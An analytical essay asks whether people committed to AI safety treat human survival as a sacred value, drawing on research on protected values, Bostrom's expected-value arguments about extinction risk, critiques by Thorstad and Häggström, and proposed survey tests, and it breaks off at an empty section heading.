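# Do people committed to AI safety treat human survival as a sacred value?

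## What a sacred value is, and the claim about AI safety

In psychology, a sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. Many people treat human life, friendship or the right to vote this way. People in the AI safety movement work to stop advanced artificial intelligence from killing everyone or nearly everyone, and some critics have compared their language to that of religion. Whether they treat human survival as sacred in the psychologists' sense is an empirical question about how they respond to offers to trade it for such goods.

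Suppose that a new AI system would cure most diseases a few years early but raise the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that added risk amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone committed to AI safety might weigh those deaths against the deaths the cures would prevent. Or she might refuse to consider the trade at all, and think worse of whoever proposed it.

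The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes nearly this offer in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks what people alive today stand to gain or lose from superintelligence, an AI more capable than all of humanity together. It might give them far longer lives or kill them. The answer depends on his assumptions, and under some of them launching immediately is better for people alive today even at a 95% chance of disaster. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In number of deaths alone, the eight million in the example above equal about 47 days of ordinary mortality.

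In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom calls the case for rushing ahead abhorrent. He also predicts that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a thousand-year life, would rudely ask what the questioner had been smoking instead of naming a percentage.

That prediction is about the average person. If Haggstrom is right, a safety researcher who refuses the offer may only be doing what most people would do, and her refusal means little without a comparison group. Bostrom, whom Haggstrom describes as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, weighed the trade numerically. So at least one person with a long record of concern about extinction does not find the trade unthinkable, and the claim about AI safety can only be about how common refusal is.

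### Sacred and protected values

The usual definition of a sacred value comes from Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value sacred when a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members will not compare it with everyday goods. The community need not be religious. Their examples include racial equality among social democrats and individual autonomy among radical libertarians, as well as fundamentalists' faith in God. They caution in a footnote that what a community declares about a value is an expressed preference, which its members' choices may contradict. For example, a parent may say that no sum could justify a risk to her child but still drive the child to the cinema.

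Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, had reached nearly the same idea from research on decision making. A protected value resists trade-offs with other values, economic ones above all. They proposed that it does so because it rests on a deontological rule, meaning a rule about which acts a person may do, whatever the results. If that is right, several other properties should come with it:

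- quantity insensitivity, or judging a violation equally wrong whatever its size
- agent relativity, or caring about one's own part in a violation more than about whether it happens
- a sense that the rule binds as a moral obligation
- anger at the thought of making the trade
- denial, through wishful thinking, that any trade is necessary

Across the five studies in *Protected Values*, each of these went along with resistance to trade-offs.

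Forests are the standard example. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) report that people who protect forests in this sense tend to say that destroying a large one is no worse than destroying a small one. They also say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anybody else's behaviour. This second view is an example of agent relativity. An AI safety researcher who turns down a job at an AI company, knowing that a less careful person will take it, may be following the same sort of rule.

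Baron and Leshner also define protected values in economic terms. Most pairs of goods have a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one that makes up for losing a little of the other. For a protected value that rate is infinite, because no amount of money makes up for even the smallest loss. This causes trouble when answers are averaged. If a hundred people say what they would pay to save a forest, and one says that no sum is too large, the average is infinite whatever the others say. For extinction the rate would be something like dollars per percentage point of risk, and a person who holds survival sacred has no finite rate.

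Psychologists disagree about whether these values are mostly prohibitions or also include duties to act. Baron and Leshner describe them as rules against acts. For example, people with a protected value for forests are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental choices and found the reverse, with protected values more often associated with a duty to act. Both kinds of rule could exist in AI safety ("do not build it", "do whatever might stop it"), and a questionnaire that covered only prohibitions could miss the duties to act.

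### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Refusing a trade and agonising over one can both be signs of a sacred value, depending on what the value is traded against. Tetlock's theory therefore distinguishes three kinds of trade-off, and Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, give everyday examples of each. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, such as higher pay against a shorter journey to work. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when a village council must choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a manager can improve poor working conditions or clean up severe pollution, but not both.

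Hanselmann and Tanner had 83 students in Zurich rate the difficulty and unpleasantness of such choices on seven-point scales. Taboo choices were the easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.34, against 2.89 for routine choices and 5.25 for tragic ones. They were also slightly more unpleasant than routine choices (3.28 against 2.90), while tragic choices were much more so (4.75). A sacred value seems to make a decision easier but slightly more unpleasant. However, the differences between taboo and routine choices are small, and the comparison is imperfect because one of the two jobs in the routine example involved something the students held partly sacred.

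*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people meet taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with them once someone presents them as routine or tragic. Accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for company profits is a taboo trade-off for anyone who holds survival sacred. Bostrom writes that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. This comparison puts lives on both sides, so someone could take it seriously without giving up a sacred value. A fair test of whether people refuse to trade away survival therefore has to put an ordinary good, such as money, on the other side.

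### Three markers

Three observable responses follow from these definitions. Refusal to trade means that a person will accept no added risk, however small, in exchange for any benefit, however large. Quantity insensitivity means that the person judges adding a thousandth of a percentage point of extinction risk to be as wrong as adding a full percentage point. Outrage is anger or contempt toward anyone who proposes the trade or even dwells on it. Experimental subjects felt this toward a fictional hospital administrator who weighed a child's life against his budget.

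Each of these has other causes. Someone who expects a new AI system to kill everyone will refuse any plausible payment to build it, simply because the expected harm outweighs the money. A negotiator may claim to have no price in order to get a better offer, a ploy that Baron and Leshner describe as frequent. People also neglect quantity in many matters that aren't sacred to them, because very large numbers and very small probabilities are hard to grasp intuitively. Anger may be a response to recklessness, or to a few people deciding for everyone else.

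One person can also show some markers of a sacred value without the others. Haggstrom is openly angry with Bostrom, though part of his anger is about what he sees as an evasive way of arguing. Yet he states terms for building superintelligence. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population first, and he concedes that requiring it from literally everyone would amount to a ban, which he finds "a bit much". These terms show that he is not an absolutist, though his tone alone would suggest he is.

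In ordinary samples, the responses tend to occur together. Hanselmann and Tanner report that scores on a questionnaire about refusing trade-offs correlate above 0.76 with scores for moral outrage, although the two still emerge as distinct factors. They overlap enough to suggest that they are signs of the same thing, but differ enough that each adds information. Nobody appears to have measured all three responses in people committed to AI safety, so for now the evidence has to come from other sources.

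### Strong preference, moral conviction and identity fusion

A large enough benefit would outweigh a strong preference, even if nobody could ever offer that benefit. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Someone who accepts that figure will refuse almost every real trade that increases existential risk, but she would accept one if the benefit were large enough. From the outside, she is hard to tell apart from someone who would refuse whatever the benefit, which makes her the most awkward case for this report's question. But the difference is real, and Hanselmann and Tanner cite several studies that found sacred values distinct from attitudes that people merely hold strongly.

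Moral conviction is the sense that one's position on an issue reflects core beliefs about right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures it by asking people whether their position reflects such beliefs, and gives Greta Thunberg's stand on climate change as an example (Skitka, 2021). Moral conviction describes the basis of an attitude, whereas a sacred value is defined by whether its holder will trade it for other things.

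Sacred values and strong moral feelings overlap a good deal. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, who offered people extra money if they would let the researchers donate to a lobby group on the opposing side. Relatively few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. Sloman argues that sacred values, rather than moral feelings as such, produce this refusal to compromise, because an absolute rule is a more precise idea than a moral feeling. He cites no experiment that separates the two, so his argument is about definitions. The distinction is still useful here, because a person can think it deeply wrong to gamble with extinction and yet accept a tiny added risk in return for ending malaria.

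Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person experiences a threat to the group as a threat to herself. It is an attachment to people rather than to a value, but it can lead to the same sacrifices as a sacred value. Sloman recounts the anthropologist Scott Atran's work on suicide bombers, an extreme case in which fusion and sacred values occur together. Two of the men involved in a 2008 attack in Dimona, Israel, had played on the same neighbourhood football team, and Atran finds that people in violent conflicts more generally refuse to trade their goals for money. Fusion can also occur without a sacred value. For example, someone might take a large pay cut to work on AI safety out of loyalty to her friends there, and would have done the same if they had been working on malaria.

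The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "sacred" much more loosely. He has collected 62 correlates of the things people treat as sacred, all listed in the forum post *Sacred values of future AIs*. Some are close to the markers above, such as that people dislike putting money prices on sacred things and take offence when others deny their sacred views. He also includes very different ones, such as that sacred things bring on tears and goosebumps, feel less limited by physics, and suit non-profit organisations better than companies. Hanson's explanation is that groups bond over what they hold sacred, and people agree about a thing more easily when they all view it as if from a distance, in vague and idealised terms.

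The list of 62 correlates is a rich description but a weak test, because it includes no rule for how many correlates make a value sacred, and with so many to choose from, something will nearly always fit. The forum post unintentionally illustrates this. Its author had the chatbot Claude rate how well the 62 items fit the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that companies train into AI systems, and then listed 19 good fits and ten bad ones. Refusal, quantity insensitivity and outrage make better tests, since a researcher can question someone and find the marker absent.

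### Who counts as committed, and what P(doom) means

Commitment to AI safety means sustained work, donating or campaigning aimed at preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI. This includes technical researchers, policy staff, donors and campaigners, but not people who only tell a pollster they are worried.

There is good reason to expect these people to differ. Some researchers work inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* notes that several of them went there under the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI would kill everyone, and in the hope of making the companies safer. Taking such a job means accepting some compromise with the technology they fear. Policy staff bargain as part of their job. Donors choose among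 causes, and a donor who divides her money between malaria nets and AI safety has compared the two in some way, even if she says the values involved can't be compared.

Campaigners have a professional reason to sound absolute. Sloman describes a study in which the political scientist Morgan Marietta showed students either absolutist or consequence-based rhetoric on issues such as gun ownership. The absolutist rhetoric did not change their opinions, but it made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic bargaining. A slogan that admits no exceptions may therefore be effective campaigning without reliably showing what its author would accept in private.

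Political background could matter as much as occupation. When Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about selling votes, body organs and adoption rights, liberals, conservatives and socialists were angry, while libertarians barely minded. There were only 12 libertarians, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, surveying libertarian-leaning AI safety donors could produce the opposite result from surveying street protesters.

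Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out from any cause. P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Quoted figures are not always comparable, because some are overall probabilities and others assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Bostrom uses one value for a launch today and others for later dates. Samuel reports 99.5% for Yudkowsky and "above 95 percent" for Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

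P(doom) is a person's estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and it doesn't show whether they hold survival sacred. Someone at 95% may be willing to accept some risk of extinction for a large enough benefit, but still refuse to build AI because no realistic benefit would justify a risk that high. Someone at 1% may hold survival sacred. The most pessimistic people get most of the attention, but their refusal to build real AI systems is the weakest evidence of a sacred value. Their answers are informative only when they are asked to assume that the risk is small.

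### The comparison with religion

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, complains of "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" among the people he calls doomers. Much of the essay is about the dangers of AI, so he is objecting to how they talk, not to worry as such. Haggstrom, who quotes the remark, answers that Amodei himself expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks how anyone could discuss that without sounding like science fiction. This is a fair reply about science fiction, but Haggstrom does not address the comparison to religion.

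Samuel compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit but never as both at once. To her, the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone is a worldview, whose assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence depend on each other so closely that an outsider has trouble finding the faulty part. She says the same of the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with reasons that a critic can dispute. They argue that companies grow AI systems from data instead of designing them part by part, and that nobody understands the result well enough to control it. Soares rejects the word "risk". He told Samuel that people in a car heading for a cliff do not discuss gravity risk, but shout to stop the car. Samuel found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling".

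None of this settles whether survival is a sacred value, because resembling a religion is different from refusing to make trade-offs. *Violation of Sacredness and Violence* (Chen, 2017) separates the two in a model of sacredness with four components: a source of meaning, the experience of awe, protection against the profane, and relationship to religion. The claim about AI safety concerns only protection against the profane. Members of a movement with prophets, an apocalypse and its own vocabulary could still willingly accept small risks in exchange for other benefits, while a calm economist could refuse any such trade.

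The religious comparison would seem to fit Yudkowsky best, but according to Samuel, he started out wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI. He still thinks it desirable, because he sees no other way for humanity to settle the galaxies, and he thinks it could in principle be built safely. In Samuel's account, he changed his estimate of the odds of that happening.

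## Other reasons to refuse a trade-off with extinction risk

A person can refuse every trade that adds to extinction risk without holding survival sacred. She may have worked out that no benefit on offer is large enough. She may think that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives without their consent. Or she may doubt that the benefit would ever arrive. Any of these reasons would lead her to refuse when a company proposes to build something dangerous, so a real refusal is weak evidence of why she refused. Her reason affects her answer when the terms of the offer change.

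### Expected value with enormous stakes

The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability, so even a tiny chance of a sufficiently valuable outcome can outweigh a large and certain benefit. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind about extinction in 2003. He argued that utilitarians who want to maximize expected total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026). Existential risk includes both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Faster technology would bring a good future forward by years or decades, but an existential catastrophe would destroy a future that could last for billions of years, as galaxies do. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

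Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the argument in lives. It needs four premises:

1. The value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. A life counts the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person exists yet.
3. Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives (ten thousand trillion) of about a hundred years each.
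4. A small chance of saving those lives is worth the number of lives multiplied by the chance.

A millionth of one percentage point is one in a hundred million. Multiplying that probability by 10¹⁶ lives gives a hundred million lives, the figure Haggstrom quotes against Bostrom. Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ conservative. His estimate rises to 10⁵² lives if people settle other star systems and minds can run on computers.

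From this he derives a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so people following maximin would choose as though extinction were certain, which Bostrom says means they should start partying. Similarly, someone who literally refused all extinction risk could not do anything.

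### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by one year, and that superintelligence would otherwise save everyone who is going to die in that year. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a rate of 170,000 deaths a day, so the delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. If AI kills everyone, about 8.2 billion people will die. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion).

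Someone who counts only people alive today would therefore accept a year's delay if it cut extinction risk by one percentage point, but not if it cut the risk by only half a point, so she is not an absolutist about survival.

If she counts future people as Bostrom does, a millionth of a percentage point of extinction risk is worth at least a hundred million lives, so 62 million lives are worth at most about 0.6 millionths of a point. Her threshold is now more than a million times lower. To reject the delay, she would have to believe that an extra year of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction by less than one in 160 million. Nobody can estimate the effects of research that precisely. In practice she will favour every such delay and will seem to refuse all trade-offs, although there is still a rate at which she would trade extinction risk for lives.

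This simplified calculation counts lives instead of years of life, and it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, including accidents and murders, from the day it arrived. If new cures instead gave each of the 62 million only ten more years, while extinction took forty years from everybody alive, the threshold for someone who counts only the living would be about 0.19 points. If launching at once carried a 20% chance of killing everyone, it would have only an 80% chance of saving the 62 million, and the original threshold of 0.76 would drop to about 0.61. These corrections are small compared with the factor of a million that comes from counting future people.

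That factor is also the one critics dispute most. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the first two premises for the sake of argument and objects to how Bostrom combines the others. Humanity reaches 10¹⁶ lives only by surviving ten million centuries in a row. If the risk of catastrophe in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach even one in a hundred million, r has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds small, but it requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody now alive can influence.

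Thorstad also objects that such sums ignore background risk, the danger from all other threats. Surviving AI is worth less if an engineered plague kills everyone a few centuries later. Background risk greatly affects the threshold for the year of delay. If humanity gets past AI but still faces a 20% risk in every later century, it can expect about four more centuries. At Bostrom's figure of a billion people per century, that makes four billion future lives, fewer than the number of people alive now. Counting both groups puts the threshold at about half a percentage point, compared with about 0.06 points if the background risk is 1% per century.

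So someone who weighs costs and benefits and counts future people looks like an absolutist only if she also expects existential risk to fall soon to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis. People in AI safety often hope that a well-designed superintelligence would prevent later catastrophes, so the belief is not unusual among them. If she gave it up, she should become noticeably more willing to accept trade-offs with extinction risk.

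Other critics reject the fourth premise, about multiplying tiny chances by huge values. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people on a restored Earth. On ordinary moral intuitions, no future is good enough to justify trading that utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One possible explanation is that value has an upper limit. If that limit is fairly low, tiny chances of astronomically large futures no longer dominate every decision.

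To tell whether people who rely on Bostrom's calculation hold human survival as a sacred value, we need to know if they would change their answer if they came to think the calculation was wrong. Whether it is right doesn't much matter for this question.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Before his attack on Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström made a different case against haste in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He thinks the differences mostly make Altman's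 position worse. Eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask the people he would put at risk.

The last difference suggests a side constraint, a rule that forbids an act whatever good it would bring. The argument is that exposing people to a serious risk of death wrongs them unless they agree to it. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to such a risk, and almost nobody has agreed. A large benefit does not make up for the missing agreement, even if it goes to the same people who bear the risk. So building superintelligence is wrong, however large the benefit. The claim about benefits makes this a constraint, because someone who weighs harms against benefits could accept everything before it and count the lack of consent as one more harm.

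Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar complaint. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him saying at a summit in New Delhi that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". People can choose to play Russian roulette, but the companies are imposing the risk on everyone else. The comparison leaves out any benefit from AI, though, so someone who simply thinks the odds are terrible, or who holds survival sacred, could also make it. Russell's research centre works towards "provably beneficial" AI, which suggests that a good enough proof of safety would satisfy him.

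Bostrom's preferred comparison with risky surgery answers the charge of recklessness but not the complaint about consent. Surgeons need the patient's consent too, and Häggström points out in a later essay that Bostrom never mentions this requirement in his paper.

The main difficulty with the consent argument is that, as Häggström concedes, giving everyone a veto amounts to a ban, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made the world richer. Without a veto, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't transfer well to engineering on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is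 a sensible retreat, but it changes the argument. A minority who voted against superintelligence would still bear the risk, so the rule is now about who may decide.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong in itself, because driving to work might kill a pedestrian and playing outside might, in principle, start an epidemic that ends humanity. He adds that anyone who argues about which risks are too high has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter. He is right that a ban on every risk would forbid ordinary life, but accepting a limit does not commit a person to weighing results. Someone could hold that a risk of one in a billion needs nobody's permission and that a risk of one in a hundred always does, however large the benefit. A consequentialist would raise the limit as the benefit grew.

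Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to object to. He would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, and he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. (A few wrong turns in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) He is less sure about a one-in-a-million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously. However, he won't declare the risk forbidden based on that calculation alone, because it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary cost. He also calls counting future lives an "impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone now living by 2030. His opposition to building superintelligence therefore does not depend on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

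Häggström also gives a practical reason to be wary of small risks, which is that they accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. A person who refuses a seemingly small risk may be refusing the combined risk of the whole series, and an interviewer could easily mistake this for indifference to quantity.

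Whether the consent argument rules out superintelligence also depends on how people would vote. Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström expects the average person to reject the idea rudely. Neither offers data. If Decker is right and the public knowingly agreed to the gamble, people who object on grounds of consent would have to drop that objection and find another reason if they still wanted to refuse.

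### Doubting that the trade exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares often deny that a trade-off exists, which can seem like refusing to make it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they answer readers who suspect them of putting human survival ahead of a flourishing future for other kinds of mind. They see no "fundamental tension" between the two. They argue that backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future keeps people alive and is also the best way to get a good long-term future. "This battle is an illusion", they write, and they blame misunderstandings about the real trade-offs.

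They argue that a superintelligence built on the current trajectory would very probably kill everyone. They also think it would be unlikely to create anything of value afterwards, because it might not be conscious and would probably have no interest in filling the universe with happy minds. Finally, they argue that waiting would only delay the benefits, since humanity can build superintelligence later, when it understands what it is doing. If all this is true, a fast launch has almost no benefit to weigh against the risk.

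Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a conflict between humans and other minds. Their answer works less well for the conflict between safety and early cures, because people who die during the wait do not benefit from what comes after it. They can reply that launching now would not save those people either. If a launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the 62 million would have only a 5% chance of being saved, and a year's delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. The expected loss from waiting is then small, but it is zero only if doom is certain. It also grows with every year of waiting, and they want a long wait. An eighty-year-old who thinks disaster is much less likely than they do has a real conflict of interest with them.

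People may disbelieve the stated risk as well as the stated benefit. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. They judged it very unlikely but called further work on the question "highly desirable", and the test went ahead without it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom explains why a careful person might doubt such a judgement. When an analysis gives a catastrophe a minute probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may be far greater, and most of the real risk then comes from that possibility. A safety researcher asked to imagine a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction may silently replace it with one in a thousand, in which case her refusal would not show how she would respond to the stated risk.

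Disbelief is also hard to interpret because Baron and Spranca listed denial that any trade is necessary among the properties of protected values. Saying "there is no real conflict here" can therefore reflect either a considered judgement or a protected value. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons that a critic can check, and they say outright that humanity should build superintelligence someday, which one would not expect from people who cannot bear to consider it. But having reasons does not rule out wishful thinking. A better test would be to ask a disbeliever to suppose, for the sake of argument, that the benefit is real and the risk is as small as stated. If she then weighs the offer, her disbelief was probably sincere.

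### How the four would respond to a changed offer

The table gives the expected answers of four hypothetical people, each of whom has only one of these reasons. These answers follow from the definitions and arguments above, not from survey data.

| Change in the offer | Holds survival sacred | Calculator | Believes in side constraints | Disbelieves the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit rises | Still refuses | Accepts once it exceeds the expected loss | Still refuses | Still refuses, expecting no benefit to arrive |
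| The risk falls towards zero | Refuses while any added risk remains | Accepts once it is below her threshold | Accepts once it is as small as everyday risks | Accepts if she believes the new figure |
| Everyone consents | Still refuses | Gives the same answer as before | Accepts | Still refuses, and thinks everyone mistaken |
| Extinction risk stands on both sides | Agonises, then usually takes the smaller risk | Takes the smaller risk with little distress | May refuse to impose a risk even to prevent a larger one | Disputes one of the two risks |
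| Someone merely asks | Takes offence | Offers a number, or a way to find one | Answers, and asks who gets to decide | Disputes the premise |

Offering a larger benefit distinguishes the calculator from the other three only if the benefit is large enough. A calculator who uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives will refuse a cure for every disease as firmly as an absolutist would. Lowering the risk is a better test for her, because she will accept the trade-off once the risk falls below a definite, though perhaps extremely small, threshold.

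Sacred values and side constraints are the hardest to tell apart. If Baron and Spranca are right that protected values rest on deontological rules, a rule against gambling with people's lives could be one of those rules. The clearest test is whether a person would still refuse the trade-off if everyone agreed to it. Someone who objects only to the lack of consent would no longer object, whereas someone who holds survival sacred still would. The test has to be hypothetical, because universal agreement will never happen, and it doesn't separate the two groups completely. Someone who thinks future generations must also consent would still refuse, since people who do not exist yet cannot agree to anything, and she would be hard to distinguish from someone with a sacred value.

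Some people's answers will also fit a column other than their own. If survival works like the forests in Baron and Leshner's research, some people who hold it sacred will refuse to launch a risky AI even when launching it would lower the total risk of extinction, as a believer in side constraints would. Others, who feel a duty to protect humanity by any means, will launch it.

What a person wants to survive could also be informative. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and says its evolution into something other than *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe and might even be very desirable. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise care about minds that run on transistors. Someone who shares this view and weighs outcomes should accept a peaceful future in which people gradually and willingly become something else. Someone who holds the human species itself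 sacred would see that future as a loss, whatever the successors were like.

### Mixed cases

Real people are unlikely to fit just one column. A priority that began as a calculation may become a sacred value. Someone who has worked through Bostrom's calculation a few times and always reached the same answer can reasonably stop repeating it and follow maxipok as a rule. After some years among colleagues who follow the same rule, she may come to find it improper to ask about exceptions. This is a guess, since no study seems to have followed people through such a change.

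*Beyond Existential Risk* contains an example that could detect whether someone treats the rule as absolute, though the paper uses it to argue against maxipok. In the example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who still calculates would reject the world government, while someone for whom the rule has become absolute would accept it because it removes the risk. She might dispute the 5%, so she would need to be asked to take that figure as given.

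Some people may also hold survival sacred first and use the calculations to justify it afterwards. One sign would be applying Bostrom's numbers only to AI. The same 10¹⁶ lives are at stake in an engineered pandemic, so someone who relies on that figure should be willing to move her donations to pandemic prevention if they would reduce existential risk more per dollar. Some inconsistency is normal, however, because everyone who accepts Bostrom's largest estimates ignores them in some decisions. Häggström notes that under those estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe amounts to trillions of expected deaths, which would make it impossible to cross a street.

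Thorstad's corrections suggest another test. Suppose someone says she opposes any haste because of the future lives at stake, and then comes to agree that existential risk will stay at 20% per century after AI. Her threshold for a year's delay should rise from less than a millionth of a percentage point to about half a point, and she should now think some delays are not worthwhile. If she still opposes any haste, the future lives were not her real reason, or not her only one. She might now object on grounds of consent instead, which would be honest. Häggström has several arguments for his view and could give up one of them without changing his mind. Her response would be more informative if she had said beforehand which premise her refusal depended on.

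## Refusing to weigh extinction risk against money or progress

The first marker of a sacred value is refusing to trade it at any rate, which is stricter than demanding a high price. Suppose a woman demands a quadrillion dollars for each percentage point of extinction risk. She will turn down any offer a company could make for a full percentage point, since the world produces only a little over a hundred trillion dollars a year. But at that rate she should accept a million dollars for a billionth of a percentage point. Someone who holds survival sacred would refuse that offer too, and would still refuse if the risk were smaller or the sum larger.

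The definition concerns accepting more risk in return for something else. Paying to reduce risk is different, because nobody has unlimited money. Even a donor who would give up everything she owns for the slightest reduction in risk has to choose which reductions to buy, and the last one she can afford has a finite price. Most of the prices that people in AI safety have published are for reducing risk, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that these people don't treat survival as sacred.

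### Raising the offer

The best-known experiments on refusing such trades involved people living through the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question, and some ruled out any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their own people. These moral absolutists, as the researchers called them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

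Each participant then read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version from one experiment, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Ginges and colleagues measured how angry and disgusted people felt and how much they supported violent opposition to the deal.

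The added incentive reduced opposition among people who had only a strong preference, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violence among the absolutists. The symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters, although it did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would work.

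The absolutists do not seem to have refused because the price was insultingly low, although a billion dollars a year comes to less than $150 for each Israeli. The same sums softened the people who were not absolutists, and one of the settler experiments offered a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, with the same result. A remaining weakness is that people sorted themselves into the two groups by how they answered a question, so absolutists may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not capture.

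The effect does not depend on religion. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran says that material incentives also backfired over values that had no religious content at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. So a secular and fairly new cause like AI safety could produce the same reaction. *What Sustains Wars*, a later paper from the same line of research, warns that paying committed extremists to stop "could well backfire", but acknowledges that people in such conflicts also make calculated choices.

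To apply this design to AI safety, researchers could tell respondents that a company proposes to launch a risky system, and tell some of them that it will also give a tenth of the profits to malaria prevention. People who would accept the risk for a large enough benefit should object slightly less when they hear about the donation, whereas people who refuse any such trade should object more. No one seems to have tried this.

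### Questioning the absolutists

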